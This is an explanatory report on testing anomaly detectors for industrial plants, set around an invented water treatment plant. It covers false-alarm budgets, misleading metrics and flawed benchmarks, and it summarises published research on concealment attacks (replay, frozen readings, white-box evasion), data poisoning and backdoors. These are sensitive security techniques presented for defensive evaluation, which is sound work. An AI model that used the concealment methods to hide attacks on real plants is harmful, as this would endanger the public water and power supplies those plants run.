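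Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They rely on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They allow a defender to keep information secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system, as with a cryptographic key. The water plant could change its threshold after a leak, but not the physics of the dosing line, which every former operator knows.

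*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that giving the attacker full knowledge permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. A determined attacker can also expose failures that random tests would miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

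An attacker can adapt to a detector without using gradients, so the dispute about them matters less for detectors than it first appears. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. Apruzzese and colleagues report on a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector without seeing how it worked. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise in the field. At the water plant, every failed attempt on the live system could raise an alarm, but an attacker with a copy of the detector could practise without that risk. Even if real attackers never compute gradients, a provider has no good reason to test only with attacks that ignore the detector.

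The choice of attacker determines what the provider can claim. The 54 catches in 60 can support a claim about attackers who do not try to evade the detector, which is useful for planning because most attackers may be like that. The 22 catches in 40 apply to attackers who know the detector, and attackers with the same access but less knowledge should do no better. That inference depends on the testers' skill, because a weak tester with full knowledge may miss attacks that a capable outsider would find.

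For a detector that protects drinking water, the claim about Attacker A should be the main security claim.

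## Measuring detection at an alarm rate operators can handle

The claim about Attacker A allows false alarms on at most 0.1% of normal samples. At 2,880 decisions a day, that is about three false alarms a day, while a rate of 1% would mean about 29.

### False alarms for each real attack

If the invented plant suffers one attack a year, false alarms will far outnumber real ones at any of these rates:

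| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | False alarms for each real attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.8 | about 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 2.9 | about 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | about 105 |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% barely changes this, because it adds only one genuine alarm every ten years. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% removes more than 900 false alarms a year, but it requires a higher threshold, so the detector would probably miss more attacks.

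The share of genuine alarms also depends on whether the provider counts flagged samples or incidents. If the attack lasts an hour and the detector flags all 120 attacked samples, about 10% of the samples flagged that year are genuine. But operators would see that hour as one incident among roughly a thousand false alarms, so the 10% figure would mislead them even though it is accurate.

False alarms tend to come in runs, because readings taken 30 seconds apart resemble each other. An average of three a day could mean one ten-minute alarm in an otherwise quiet week. That might be easier for operators to handle than 21 separate alarms, but it could also stop the dosing pump for ten minutes. The provider should report how many separate alarms occurred and how long they lasted, as well as the false-positive rate.

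Some detectors also produce scores less often than others. One neural network in the sodium-loop study produced about one score for every 20 produced by a detector that scored each sample. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the network would raise about one false alarm a week. Blakely therefore treats the alarm budget as a ceiling on the false-positive rate rather than a count of interruptions.

A plant can set its acceptable false-alarm rate from the number of false alarms its operators can investigate, which each site decides for itself. If they can investigate one a day, the plant can accept a rate of 1 in 2,880, or about 0.035%.

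### Why the budget comes before the test

Suppose one vendor's detector catches 70% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 80% at 1%, while a rival's catches 60% and 95% at the same rates (invented figures). After the test, each vendor can quote the rate at which its own product catches more attacks. A buyer who chose the rival for its 95% detection rate would also be accepting 29 false alarms a day. If the buyer had set the maximum false-positive rate at 0.1% before the test, the first detector would be the better choice.

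Before seeing any results, Blakely set the 0.1% budget and decided to report results at it. The study has no pass mark for the detection rate, because Blakely would have had to choose one after seeing the results. A provider that needs a pass mark under the AI Act should set it at the same time as the budget.

### Why AUC and the best F1 score mislead operators

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including those that would raise hundreds of false alarms a day.

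Two hypothetical detectors show how this can mislead. Detector P scores 60% of attacked samples above every normal sample but cannot distinguish the other 40% from normal ones. Detector Q scores every attacked sample above 90% of the normal samples and below the remaining 10%.

| | AUC | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives | Detection rate at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector P | 0.80 | 60% | 64% |
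| Detector Q | 0.90 | 0% | 100% |

Q has the higher AUC, but it catches nothing until operators accept about 288 false alarms a day.

The F1 score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged samples that come from attacks, and recall is the detection rate by sample:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data, so F1 does too. If a quarter of the test samples come from attacks, a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% has a precision of 0.84 and an F1 score of 0.82. In a plant with one one-hour attack a year, the same detector would have an F1 score of about 0.004 and raise 144 false alarms a day.

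Many researchers also report the best F1 score, which they find by trying many thresholds on the test data and keeping the one that scores highest. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, describes this as the standard protocol for time-series detectors. Choosing a threshold this way requires labels showing which samples came from attacks. An operator who has to set the threshold before an attack has no such labels, so the detector will probably do worse in service.

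### Point adjustment

Point adjustment inflates the F1 score further. If a detector flags any sample during an attack, the researcher counts every sample in that attack as detected. The inflation comes from then calculating precision and recall by sample. The adjustment itself has a reasonable basis, because one alarm may be enough to make an operator investigate.

Suppose a test has 100 samples, of which 20 belong to a ten-minute attack. The detector flags one attacked sample and four normal ones.

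| | Attacked samples counted as caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As flagged | 1 of 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| After point adjustment | 20 of 20 | 4 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The alarms are the same in both rows. Point adjustment counted one correct alarm as 20, which made the four false alarms look unimportant, although four in 80 normal samples would mean 144 false alarms a day. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), an industrial benchmark, similarly shows that one long anomaly can keep precision as high as 0.8 despite two false alarms. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of evaluation measures, notes that calculating precision before the adjustment would avoid the problem. For the alarms in the table, that would give an F1 score of 0.33.

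Random alarms score well under point adjustment. A detector that flags 5% of samples at random has a 64% chance of flagging a ten-minute attack at least once, and a 99.8% chance for a one-hour attack. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) showed that random anomaly scores could match the best published methods after point adjustment. It also found that, without point adjustment, an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods, so removing the adjustment does not by itself make a published result meaningful.

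Lyu reproduced the random-score result on synthetic data, where random scores reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.891. Kim and colleagues had proposed a stricter version of point adjustment, which credits the whole anomaly only if the detector flags a minimum share of it. The random detector's score fell to 0.28 with that share set at 20%, and to 0.18 at 50%.

In the water plant's result of 54 catches in 60, a single alarm also counts as catching a whole attack episode. This is fair because each episode counts once, however long it lasts, and the provider reports false alarms separately. But long episodes are easier to catch by luck. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that raised alarms at random would catch about 2% of ten-minute episodes, 11% of one-hour episodes and 51% of six-hour episodes.

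One correction, which *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) takes from research on clustering, subtracts the score expected by chance:

adjusted score = (score − chance score) / (maximum score − chance score)

If a detector caught 60% of six-hour episodes, its adjusted score would be (0.60 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.18. The provider should therefore state how long its test episodes lasted. It also helps to set a deadline, as the water plant does by counting an alarm only if it comes before the overdosed water reaches the first customer.

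### Flawed data, leakage and tuned thresholds

A provider can use a fair measure and still get a misleading result from poor test data. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined public datasets that researchers commonly use to compare detectors. They identified four flaws:

- **Triviality.** Some anomalies are so obvious that a detector needs no learning to find them.
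- **Unrealistic density.** In some recordings, anomalies make up more than half of the test data.
- **Wrong labels.** Two nearly identical events may have different labels, so the test penalises a detector for treating them alike.
- **Run-to-failure bias.** Anomalies tend to come near the end of a recording, which favours a detector that simply guesses late.

Wu and Keogh tested whether each problem was trivial by trying to solve it with one line of code that used only basic operations, such as an average or the difference between neighbouring readings. They solved 316 of the 367 recordings (86.1%) in a widely used collection from Yahoo. They tuned their rules on the test data by searching for settings that worked on each recording, so the rules might fail in service. The result still shows that success on most of these recordings is no evidence that a complicated detector is worth having.

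The water plant can apply the same check to its own tests. If a fixed limit on pump speed catches 50 of the 60 attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, the detector's score of 54 is weak evidence that it improves on that limit.

Wu and Keogh recommend test recordings with exactly one anomaly each, so that the detector only has to locate it. This makes scores easy to interpret, but an operator does not know in advance that an attack has occurred. As they acknowledge, such a test does not measure false alarms, so the provider has to measure them separately.

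Another problem is leakage, which occurs when information from the test data reaches the detector during training. Many detectors score a sliding window of recent readings, and neighbouring windows are almost identical. An early design for the sodium-loop study in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, presented in April 2026) slid a 25-minute window across one-hour attacks, and consecutive windows shared about 96% of their data. If a developer split such windows at random, almost every test window would have a near-copy in the training set. Splitting the data by time, with a gap between the training and test periods, prevents this.

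The provider needs to set the threshold on data that it uses for neither training nor testing. If it sets the threshold on the same normal samples that it uses to measure false positives, it can always get a rate of 0.1% by choosing the threshold that produces it. The hypothetical plant could train the model on readings from January to August, set the threshold on September and October, and test on November and December. If the false-positive rate in the last two months were 0.3%, the detector would have exceeded its allowed rate. If the provider then raised the threshold, it would be tuning on the test data and would need a new test period to check the result.

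### How common these practices still are

*PaAno* (2026), which presents a new detector, criticises recent studies for relying on point adjustment and threshold tuning, and leaves point adjustment out of its own evaluation. Lyu, by contrast, says that researchers have moved to newer measures, which are now the reporting standard. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a recent paper is free of point adjustment, and should check how the score was calculated.

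The newer measures have weaknesses too. In a single-author preprint, Lyu tested them on 250 recordings by comparing detectors that had no skill with the best of six real ones. With one random attempt per recording, the unskilled detectors reached 90% of the best real score on at most 11% of recordings. Lyu then made 41 attempts per recording and kept the best:

| Measure | Recordings where one random attempt came close | Recordings where the best of 41 attempts came close |
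|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms near an anomaly | 11% | 98% |
| AUC | 4% | 60% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 8% |

The last measure (AUPRC) summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. It is hard to inflate when anomalies are rare, because a random detector's precision stays close to the share of anomalous samples. In Lyu's main dataset, the median share was 0.34%.

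Developers of real detectors can gain the same advantage without intending to cheat. Training a neural network involves random choices, so a developer may train it ten times and report only the best run. Lyu recommends reporting a single run or stating the number of runs, and prefers measures based on precision and recall. One such measure, AUPRC, also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so an operator would still need the detection rate at an alarm rate the plant can handle.

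### Detection rates on a simulator and a real plant

Blakely's preprint, from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, compares 11 detectors on two processes. One is the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard 53-channel simulation of a chemical plant. The other is the sodium test loop, a real facility with 143 channels that moves liquid sodium and heat through pipes.

Of the eleven detectors, four are classical statistical methods, including PCA, and two are neural networks. Another two test for broken relationships between channels, and the other three are designed to learn which channels influence which. Blakely trained all eleven on normal data and used the same settings for both processes.

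Blakely then altered recordings of normal operation to imitate attacks at four severity levels. Level 1 stays close to normal variation. Level 2 uses more of each channel's permitted range without leaving it, level 3 concentrates on the ends of that range, and level 4 can go beyond it. The table gives the best per-sample detection rate in each family, classical and neural, for level 2 attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A dash means the simulator lacks the equipment for that attack.

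| Simulated attack | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors shifted together | 1.00 | 0.12 | – | – |
| False oscillation in the flow readings | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
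| Related channels shifted together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Sensors fixed at unusual values | 1.00 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Sensors made gradually less precise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with missing readings | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The classical family had seven perfect scores on the plant and six out of seven on the simulator. The neural detectors did well on two or three simulator attacks but never exceeded 0.12 on the plant. No detector in any family caught replay on the simulator either. Simulator results can be badly misleading. Under the false oscillation, the best classical detector flagged every attacked sample in the simulation but only 6% on the real plant.

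These figures somewhat favour the classical family, because each classical figure is the best of four detectors and each neural figure is the best of two. The best detector can also differ between attacks, so a plant might have to run several at once to get all seven perfect scores. Four detectors, each limited to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, could together raise almost 12 false alarms a day.

Combining detectors can still help, because one may catch attacks that another misses. Change-point detection, one of the classical methods, measures how fast readings change. It did no better than chance when an attack shifted readings by a constant amount, because the differences between consecutive samples stayed the same. When an attack fixed sensors at unusual values, it did worse than chance, with an AUC of about 0.44, because a fixed sensor varies less than a healthy one. PCA detected the fixed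 sensors perfectly. A plant that combines detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things and set a single alarm budget for all of them together.

#### The limit-alarm baseline

Blakely also tested a simple limit alarm, which goes off when a reading leaves its permitted range. It raised no false alarms. Its detection rate on the attack that fixes sensors at unusual values was zero at levels 1 and 2, 0.67 at level 3 and 0.83 at level 4. Across the eight attacks that alter a channel with limits, however, its median detection rate was zero up to level 3 and 0.11 at level 4.

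Blakely designed level 2 to stay within the permitted range, so the zeros there are expected. The low rates at level 4 are more informative because they show that even severe attacks often kept most samples inside the limits. The water plant should keep its limit alarms, which are cheap and raise few alarms, but they would not replace the detector.

#### Whether the ranking carries over

A plant that cannot test every detector might want to choose one using simulator results. Blakely ranked the detectors on each process and compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. At the 0.1% budget, the correlation was 0.54 for the ten detectors Blakely could rank, and about 22% of detector pairs were in the opposite order on the two processes.

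This is weak evidence that detectors that do better on a simulator also tend to do better on a real plant. The correlation was positive at every budget Blakely tried, but its statistical significance depended on how Blakely combined the results. Simulator results could help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but the buyer would still have to measure detection rates on the plant's own data.

The ranking changed more between two attacks on the same process than between the two processes. The median correlation between attacks was 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator, compared with 0.60 across processes on the same basis. A developer with a limited testing budget may therefore learn more by adding kinds of attack than by adding a second plant.

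#### What limits the Argonne results

Blakely used only attacks that do not adapt, set the thresholds on training data, and took the attacked recordings from the training period. Models usually fit data they have seen better than new data, so the false-positive rate in service could be higher than 0.1%. Keeping it to 0.1% would then require a higher threshold, which would reduce detection. Blakely did not measure this effect, which may be larger for neural networks because they can fit training data more closely.

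The simulator and the plant are different processes, so the study cannot show that simulation caused the difference in results. Both also ran steadily almost all the time. On the plant, 96.4% of labelled segments were steady, and none were start-ups or shutdowns. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often change mode, but the study did not test this.

Because recorded data do not change in response to an attack, Blakely could not determine whether attacks that alter commands to equipment would be easier or harder to detect in a running plant.

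### Faults in real distillation plants

In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) studied faults instead of attacks and also found much lower scores on real data. They compared 30 methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and a small distillation plant in Germany. The plant ran with three mixtures, and its faults included clogging, overheating and operating errors. Some faults occurred naturally, and the researchers caused others deliberately.

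The average F1 score was 0.859 on the simulation and 0.532 on the plant, and no method exceeded 0.718 on any of the three mixtures. Hartung and colleagues attribute the difference to the plant, where sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones, faults developed gradually, and controllers partly hid faults by compensating for them. They suggest detectors should monitor control actions as well as sensor readings. In the water plant, for example, a blocked dosing line might first show up as a pump working harder to maintain a normal flow.

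Their scores are difficult to translate into alarms, because faults made up a large share of the test data. A detector that flagged every sample would have had a respectable F1 score by the ordinary formula:

| Mixture | Share of test samples from faults | F1 from flagging every sample | Average F1 of the 30 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
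| Poly(oxymethylene) ethers | 36% | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The last two columns are not strictly comparable, because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that accounts for how well each alarm overlaps with a fault. But the averages are close enough to the third column to raise doubts about whether many of the methods had learned much. The mix of samples may also explain part of the drop from the simulation, where each fault lasts a whole test run. Hartung and colleagues cite work in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on the simulation.

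The two studies appear to disagree about neural networks. On the real plant, the best deep-learning method for each mixture had an average F1 score of 0.624, compared with 0.562 for the best classical method. Picking the best method for each mixture favours deep learning, which had 26 methods to the classical family's four, just as Blakely's table favours the larger classical family. The supporting tables from Hartung and colleagues show a smaller gap for any single method. The deep-learning method with the highest average scored 0.590 across the three mixtures, ranking first on two and 28th of 30 on the third.

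How the methods rank also depends on the measure. When Hartung and colleagues averaged the scores for each type of method over the three mixtures, the classical methods came fourth of six on F1 and first on AUPRC. On one mixture, GenAD, a deep-learning method, came first on AUPRC and 29th on F1. Neither measure fixes the number of false alarms, so an operator could not tell from these scores which detector would catch the most faults at three false alarms a day.

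## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A high detection rate on fixed attacks, such as those in Blakely's study, is little evidence of how a detector will perform against an attacker who keeps adjusting the attack until the detector misses it. *A False Sense of Security* (2022) warns that developers who test industrial detectors only on known attacks create an impression of almost perfect protection.

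*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of a detector on a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. A pump doses acid to keep the pH near 7, and a pH below 5 would damage the membranes and pipes. The researchers predicted the pH with a linear model and raised an alarm when the readings kept departing from the prediction. The detector caught every attack they launched. They then assumed an attacker who knew the model, the statistical test and the threshold, and found that this attacker could push the pH below 5 without raising an alarm.

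### Measuring the damage an undetected attacker can do

An attacker who knows the detector stays below the threshold wherever the defender sets it. The detection rate is then zero at every threshold, so a ROC curve is useless. A lower threshold still helps, because the attacker has to keep the readings closer to normal and can do less harm.

Urbina and colleagues therefore measure the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, such as pH points per minute. They compare it with the average time between false alarms:

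average time between false alarms = duration of normal operation / number of false alarms

If two detectors have the same average time between false alarms, the better one is the one that lets an attacker do less damage. In the invented water plant, the alarm budget of 0.1% gives an average of 8 hours 20 minutes between false alarms.

This measure can distinguish between detectors that would all have a detection rate of zero. The attacker needed less than three minutes to bring the pH below 5 undetected when the detector used a linear model of the pH, and more than five minutes when it used the most detailed nonlinear model. With every model, the attacker could eventually bring the pH below 5. Two extra minutes would rarely be enough for an operator to respond, but they might be enough for an automatic shutdown.

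The rule that triggers the alarm also matters. Let r be the difference between a reading and its predicted value. A simple rule raises an alarm whenever the size of r exceeds a threshold τ. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) instead keeps a running total S, updated with every sample:

S_new = max(0, S_old + |r| − δ)

The CUSUM rule raises an alarm when its running total S exceeds its threshold. Subtracting the allowance δ at each sample keeps S near zero in normal operation. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold τ is 0.5 for both rules and δ is 0.05. Over 100 samples, an attacker can add up to 100 × 0.5 = 50 units of error under the simple rule without an alarm, but only 0.5 + 100 × 0.05 = 5.5 under the CUSUM. In practice, the two rules would need different thresholds to meet the same alarm budget.

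Urbina and colleagues compared the rules on a water tank, using 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. Under the simple rule, the attacker could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The CUSUM prevented overflow with 170 minutes between false alarms, or more than eight a day. That rate is about three times what the invented plant allows, and the estimate comes from only eight hours of normal operation.

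The attacks in these experiments took the most damaging step available at each moment. A carefully planned attack might do more damage, so the measured damage is not a guaranteed maximum. Urbina and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can drive a plant into any state while the readings match the predictions.

For the invented plant, a useful measure would be the shortest time Attacker A needs to raise the dose to twice the safe level without triggering an alarm. If that takes several hours, an hourly hand test of the water would probably reveal the overdose. If it takes 20 minutes, the plant needs a mechanical dose limit.

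### Hiding an attack with access to some channels

The stealthy attacker in those experiments limits the damage to avoid an alarm. Another attacker might do as much damage as possible and falsify the readings that would reveal it. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues tested how well the second strategy works against detectors that use reconstruction error.

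The false readings reach the supervisory system and the detector, but the controllers still receive the true ones. The researchers used data from a simulated water network with 43 channels and a real testbed with 82. The detector's false-positive rate was 1% on both, ten times the limit set for the invented plant.

They compared three methods of concealment. The first replays earlier readings. The second uses a neural network that the attacker has trained on intercepted normal data, knowing only the general type of detector. The third uses full knowledge of the detector and its threshold. The table gives the detection rate by sample, with detailed figures from Erba's doctoral thesis, *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), which includes this work. The rows for five channels assume that the attacker controls five particularly useful ones.

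| Channels the attacker can falsify | Replay | Attacker's own network | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network (0.60 without concealment) | | | |
| All 43 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Five | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Those of one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Real testbed (0.68 without concealment) | | | |
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Five | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Those of one controller | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

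Replay hides an attack almost completely when it covers every channel. Replaying only five channels of the simulated network made detection more likely, because the old readings disagreed with the live ones on the other 38. A provider who tested only that kind of replay could conclude that the detector resists concealment. An attacker with full knowledge and the same number of channels reduced the detection rate to 0.27 on the simulated network and 0.12 on the testbed.

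Keeping the detector secret gave limited protection. The attacker's own network worked against two other types of neural detector without changes. On the testbed, an attacker who could falsify every channel reduced the detection rate to 0.24 with 16 hours of intercepted normal data.

The researchers also ran a small live trial on the testbed. They manipulated the equipment in five ways, and the detector caught four. When they falsified the readings to hide the manipulation, it caught none. The trial assumed an attacker who could falsify every reading, and the researchers simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the network. The trial does show that an attacker could compute the false values quickly enough.

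### Attacks that need no knowledge of the detector

Erba and Tippenhauer (2022), in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, examined whether detectors learn three properties of normal data, namely agreement between channels, plausible change over time, and each channel's usual average and variation. They tried attacks that each break one of these properties. Replaying some channels breaks the agreement between channels, replaying old readings in shuffled order disrupts the change over time, and freezing a reading removes its usual variation. These attacks require no knowledge of the detector or the plant's physics.

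Erba's thesis gives the detection rates by sample for six detectors on the simulated water network:

| Detector | No concealment | Shuffled readings | Frozen readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of one channel from its past | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Comparison of one channel's pattern with its past | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Rules learned from data | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Neural network, fully connected | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
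| Neural network, recurrent | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Neural network, convolutional | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Frozen readings defeated five of the six detectors, although a simple check for channels that stop changing would have detected them. The three neural networks detected replay on some of the channels, but the detector based on learned rules did not. Its detection rate fell almost to zero when the attacker replayed only four of the 43 channels.

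Erba and Tippenhauer then combined a linear model of the network with a check for unusually low variation. Rounded to two decimal places, the combination's detection rate was 1.00 for samples with frozen or shuffled readings and 0.96 for those that the attacker's neural network had altered. But they designed it after studying these attacks and did not test it against attackers who knew how it worked, so the results are evidence only about fixed attacks.

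In *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), Erba and Tippenhauer reported that an attacker with full knowledge could completely evade a wide range of detectors, including some that don't use neural networks. Their attacks also falsified fewer samples than the earlier ones.

### A test procedure in steps

The order in which the developer and the testers work matters, because a developer who sees the attacks first can fix the detector against those particular attacks. The following procedure gives the testers the last move:

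1. Freeze the model, the threshold and any rule that delays an alarm. If the developer later repairs a weakness, the testers attack the repaired version afresh.
2. Run the fixed attacks, including replayed and frozen readings. They are cheap, and a detector that misses them has already shown a serious weakness.
3. Give the testers more knowledge in steps. They could start with knowledge of the process, then receive historical data, then a copy of the detector that answers only "alarm" or "no alarm", and finally the model, its scores and its threshold. A sharp fall in the detection rate at one step shows which information the plant most needs to protect.
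4. Check that the altered data remain physically possible. Each value must respect the limits in the attacker model. The testers also may not change past samples or use future ones, because a real attacker works on live data.
5. Record the effort, including working hours, failed attempts, queries to the copy and computing time. An evasion that took an afternoon is more worrying than one that took six weeks.
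6. Report the detection rate for each kind of attack, so that readers can see the worst result as well as the average.

The invented detector caught 54 of 60 fixed attacks but only 22 of 40 adaptive ones (55%). Suppose the adaptive attacks consisted of four kinds:

| Adaptive attack | Episodes | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden overdose | 10 | 9 |
| Overdose that starts while the plant changes its flow | 10 | 7 |
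| Overdose that builds up over an hour | 10 | 5 |
| Overdose that builds up over a day | 10 | 1 |

The average detection rate of 55% depends on how many episodes of each kind the testers staged. With 25 sudden overdoses and five of each other kind, the same detection rates would have given an average of about 73%. An attacker who knew these results would choose the day-long overdose, so its detection rate of 1 in 10 is a better guide to the danger, though ten episodes are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

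The gap between average and worst case can be large in other fields too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a difference of 23.5 percentage points for leading image classifiers, depending on how the attacker may alter the image.

### Signs that an attack was too weak

An adaptive attack can fail because the detector is strong or because the attack is weak. Researchers learned this from defences for image classifiers. Talluri's review describes how one team broke seven defences published in 2018. In 2020, other researchers ran a standard set of attacks on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, robustness was lower than originally measured, often by more than ten percentage points.

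Carlini and colleagues recommended checks that can expose a weak attack. Many of these checks compare attacks whose order of strength should be obvious. The same reasoning works for plant detectors, and the concealment results from Erba, Taormina and colleagues include some examples.

More access should never make the attacker less successful. On the real testbed, the detection rate was 0.31 when the attacker's own network could alter all 82 channels and 0.27 when it could alter only three. An attacker with access to all 82 channels can leave 79 of them alone, so 0.31 cannot be the lowest detection rate that attacker could achieve.

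Knowing more about the detector should not make an attacker less effective. On the simulated network, the detection rate was 0.14 against the attacker with full knowledge but zero against one who replayed every channel. An attacker who knows the detector can also use replay, so the provider should report zero as the worst case for that level of access.

A tester who can falsify every channel should nearly always succeed, since they can copy genuine normal readings. If the detector still catches most of these attacks, the cause may be a fault in the test software. The provider should also check whether the testers were still improving when they stopped. If they found six of the 18 missed attacks in the invented plant on the last day, they might well have found more with another week.

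Gradients need a separate check because some models give an attacker misleading ones, which is called gradient masking. An attack that relies on gradients then fails, while random changes may succeed. A detector that checks fixed rules may have no usable gradient, so a failed gradient attack is no evidence that it is robust. In the thesis, Erba dealt with this by measuring how far the readings were from satisfying each rule and having the attack reduce that distance.

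Automated tools now perform some of these checks. Talluri's AUTO-ART looks for gradient masking before it runs attacks that need more computation, then reports the worst result across several kinds of input change. Talluri reports that 92% of the models it flagged did have gradient masking, but this figure doesn't measure how many such models it missed. The evidence comes from Talluri's own tests on image classifiers. A user testing a detector for an industrial plant would still have to supply the plant's physical limits.

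These doubts apply only to the attacks the detector caught. The 18 adaptive attacks it missed are evidence of weakness regardless of the testers' skill.

### Testing a detector that retrains

If the invented plant retrained its detector on recent readings that raised no alarm, it would need to test the detector against the gradual poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied, separately from the 100 staged attacks.

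Such a test should measure how far an attacker can shift what the detector has learned over time. In an invented example, a detector flags any reading more than 1 unit from its learned average, and the plant retrains it every month. An attacker avoids alarms by keeping the readings 0.9 units above the current average. If each retraining uses only the latest month of data, the average rises by 0.9 units a month, or 10.8 units in a year. If it uses the latest 12 months, the average rises by only about 1.5 units in the first year. A longer training period slows the attacker, but it also slows the detector's adjustment to genuine changes in the plant, which may cause more false alarms.

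The testers should run the full retraining process, including any checks on new data, on two copies of the detector that differ only in whether their training data was poisoned. They need the unpoisoned copy for comparison because ordinary drift can also weaken a detector. After each retraining, they run the same stored attacks and clean readings through both copies. They should report how many retrainings it took before a chosen attack got through, and whether any data check detected the poisoning. Several rates of change are worth trying, since a check that detects a large monthly shift may miss a small one.

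A stored set of attacks will probably not reveal a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only a particular trigger activates, because ordinary test data are unlikely to contain the trigger. A backdoored detector could still catch 54 of the 60 fixed attacks. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) studied backdoor attacks on industrial detectors in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. As a precaution, the plant can train a second model from data and software it trusts, then look for readings that the two models score very differently. This comparison can still miss the backdoor if none of the readings contains the trigger.

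### Recorded data and live plants

Many of these results come from altered recordings, which do not react to an attack as a running plant would.

In power-grid simulations by Urbina and colleagues, an undetected attacker who altered the control signals could keep the grid's frequency away from its 60 Hz target when the controller responded only to the current error. A controller that also responded to the error accumulated over time brought the frequency back to 60 Hz. A tester who only added a lasting deviation to a recording would have missed this difference.

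The objection's strength depends on which systems receive the false values. The attacker in the concealment studies changes only the detector's copy of the readings, so the controllers behave as they would have anyway, and altering a recording of a real attack can represent this kind of concealment accurately. The objection is much stronger for attackers who also deceive the controller, as Attacker A can. It also applies to tests that alter recordings of normal operation, because nobody knows how the plant would have reacted.

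Urbina and colleagues consider data from real plants the best source for counting false alarms and the worst for measuring damage from attacks. They rank simulations the opposite way and put physical testbeds in between. They could not stage some pump attacks on their own testbed because switching the pumps on and off rapidly would have damaged them.

A provider can combine these sources by measuring the false-positive rate on recordings from the plant and using altered recordings to try many attacks with little effort. It should then repeat some of these attacks on a real controller connected to a simulated process, including some that the detector caught, because those might succeed once the controller reacts. If many outcomes change, the results from recordings cannot support the claim.

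The testers in the invented plant staged the 40 adaptive attacks on a real controller connected to a simulated dosing line, so most of the objection does not apply. Simulated readings may still be less noisy than real ones, which would make small falsifications easier to detect. The testers should therefore repeat some of the 22 attacks that the detector caught, with noise measured at the plant added to the simulated readings.

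## Stating how certain the result is

Even on realistic equipment, testers can stage only a small share of possible attacks. If the testers at the invented plant staged another 40 adaptive episodes of the same kinds, the detector might catch 19 or 26 instead of 22. The provider therefore needs to report both the count and the range of detection rates consistent with it.

### From a count to an interval

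Suppose each episode is an independent trial with the same probability p of raising an alarm. The probability of catching exactly k episodes out of n is then

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

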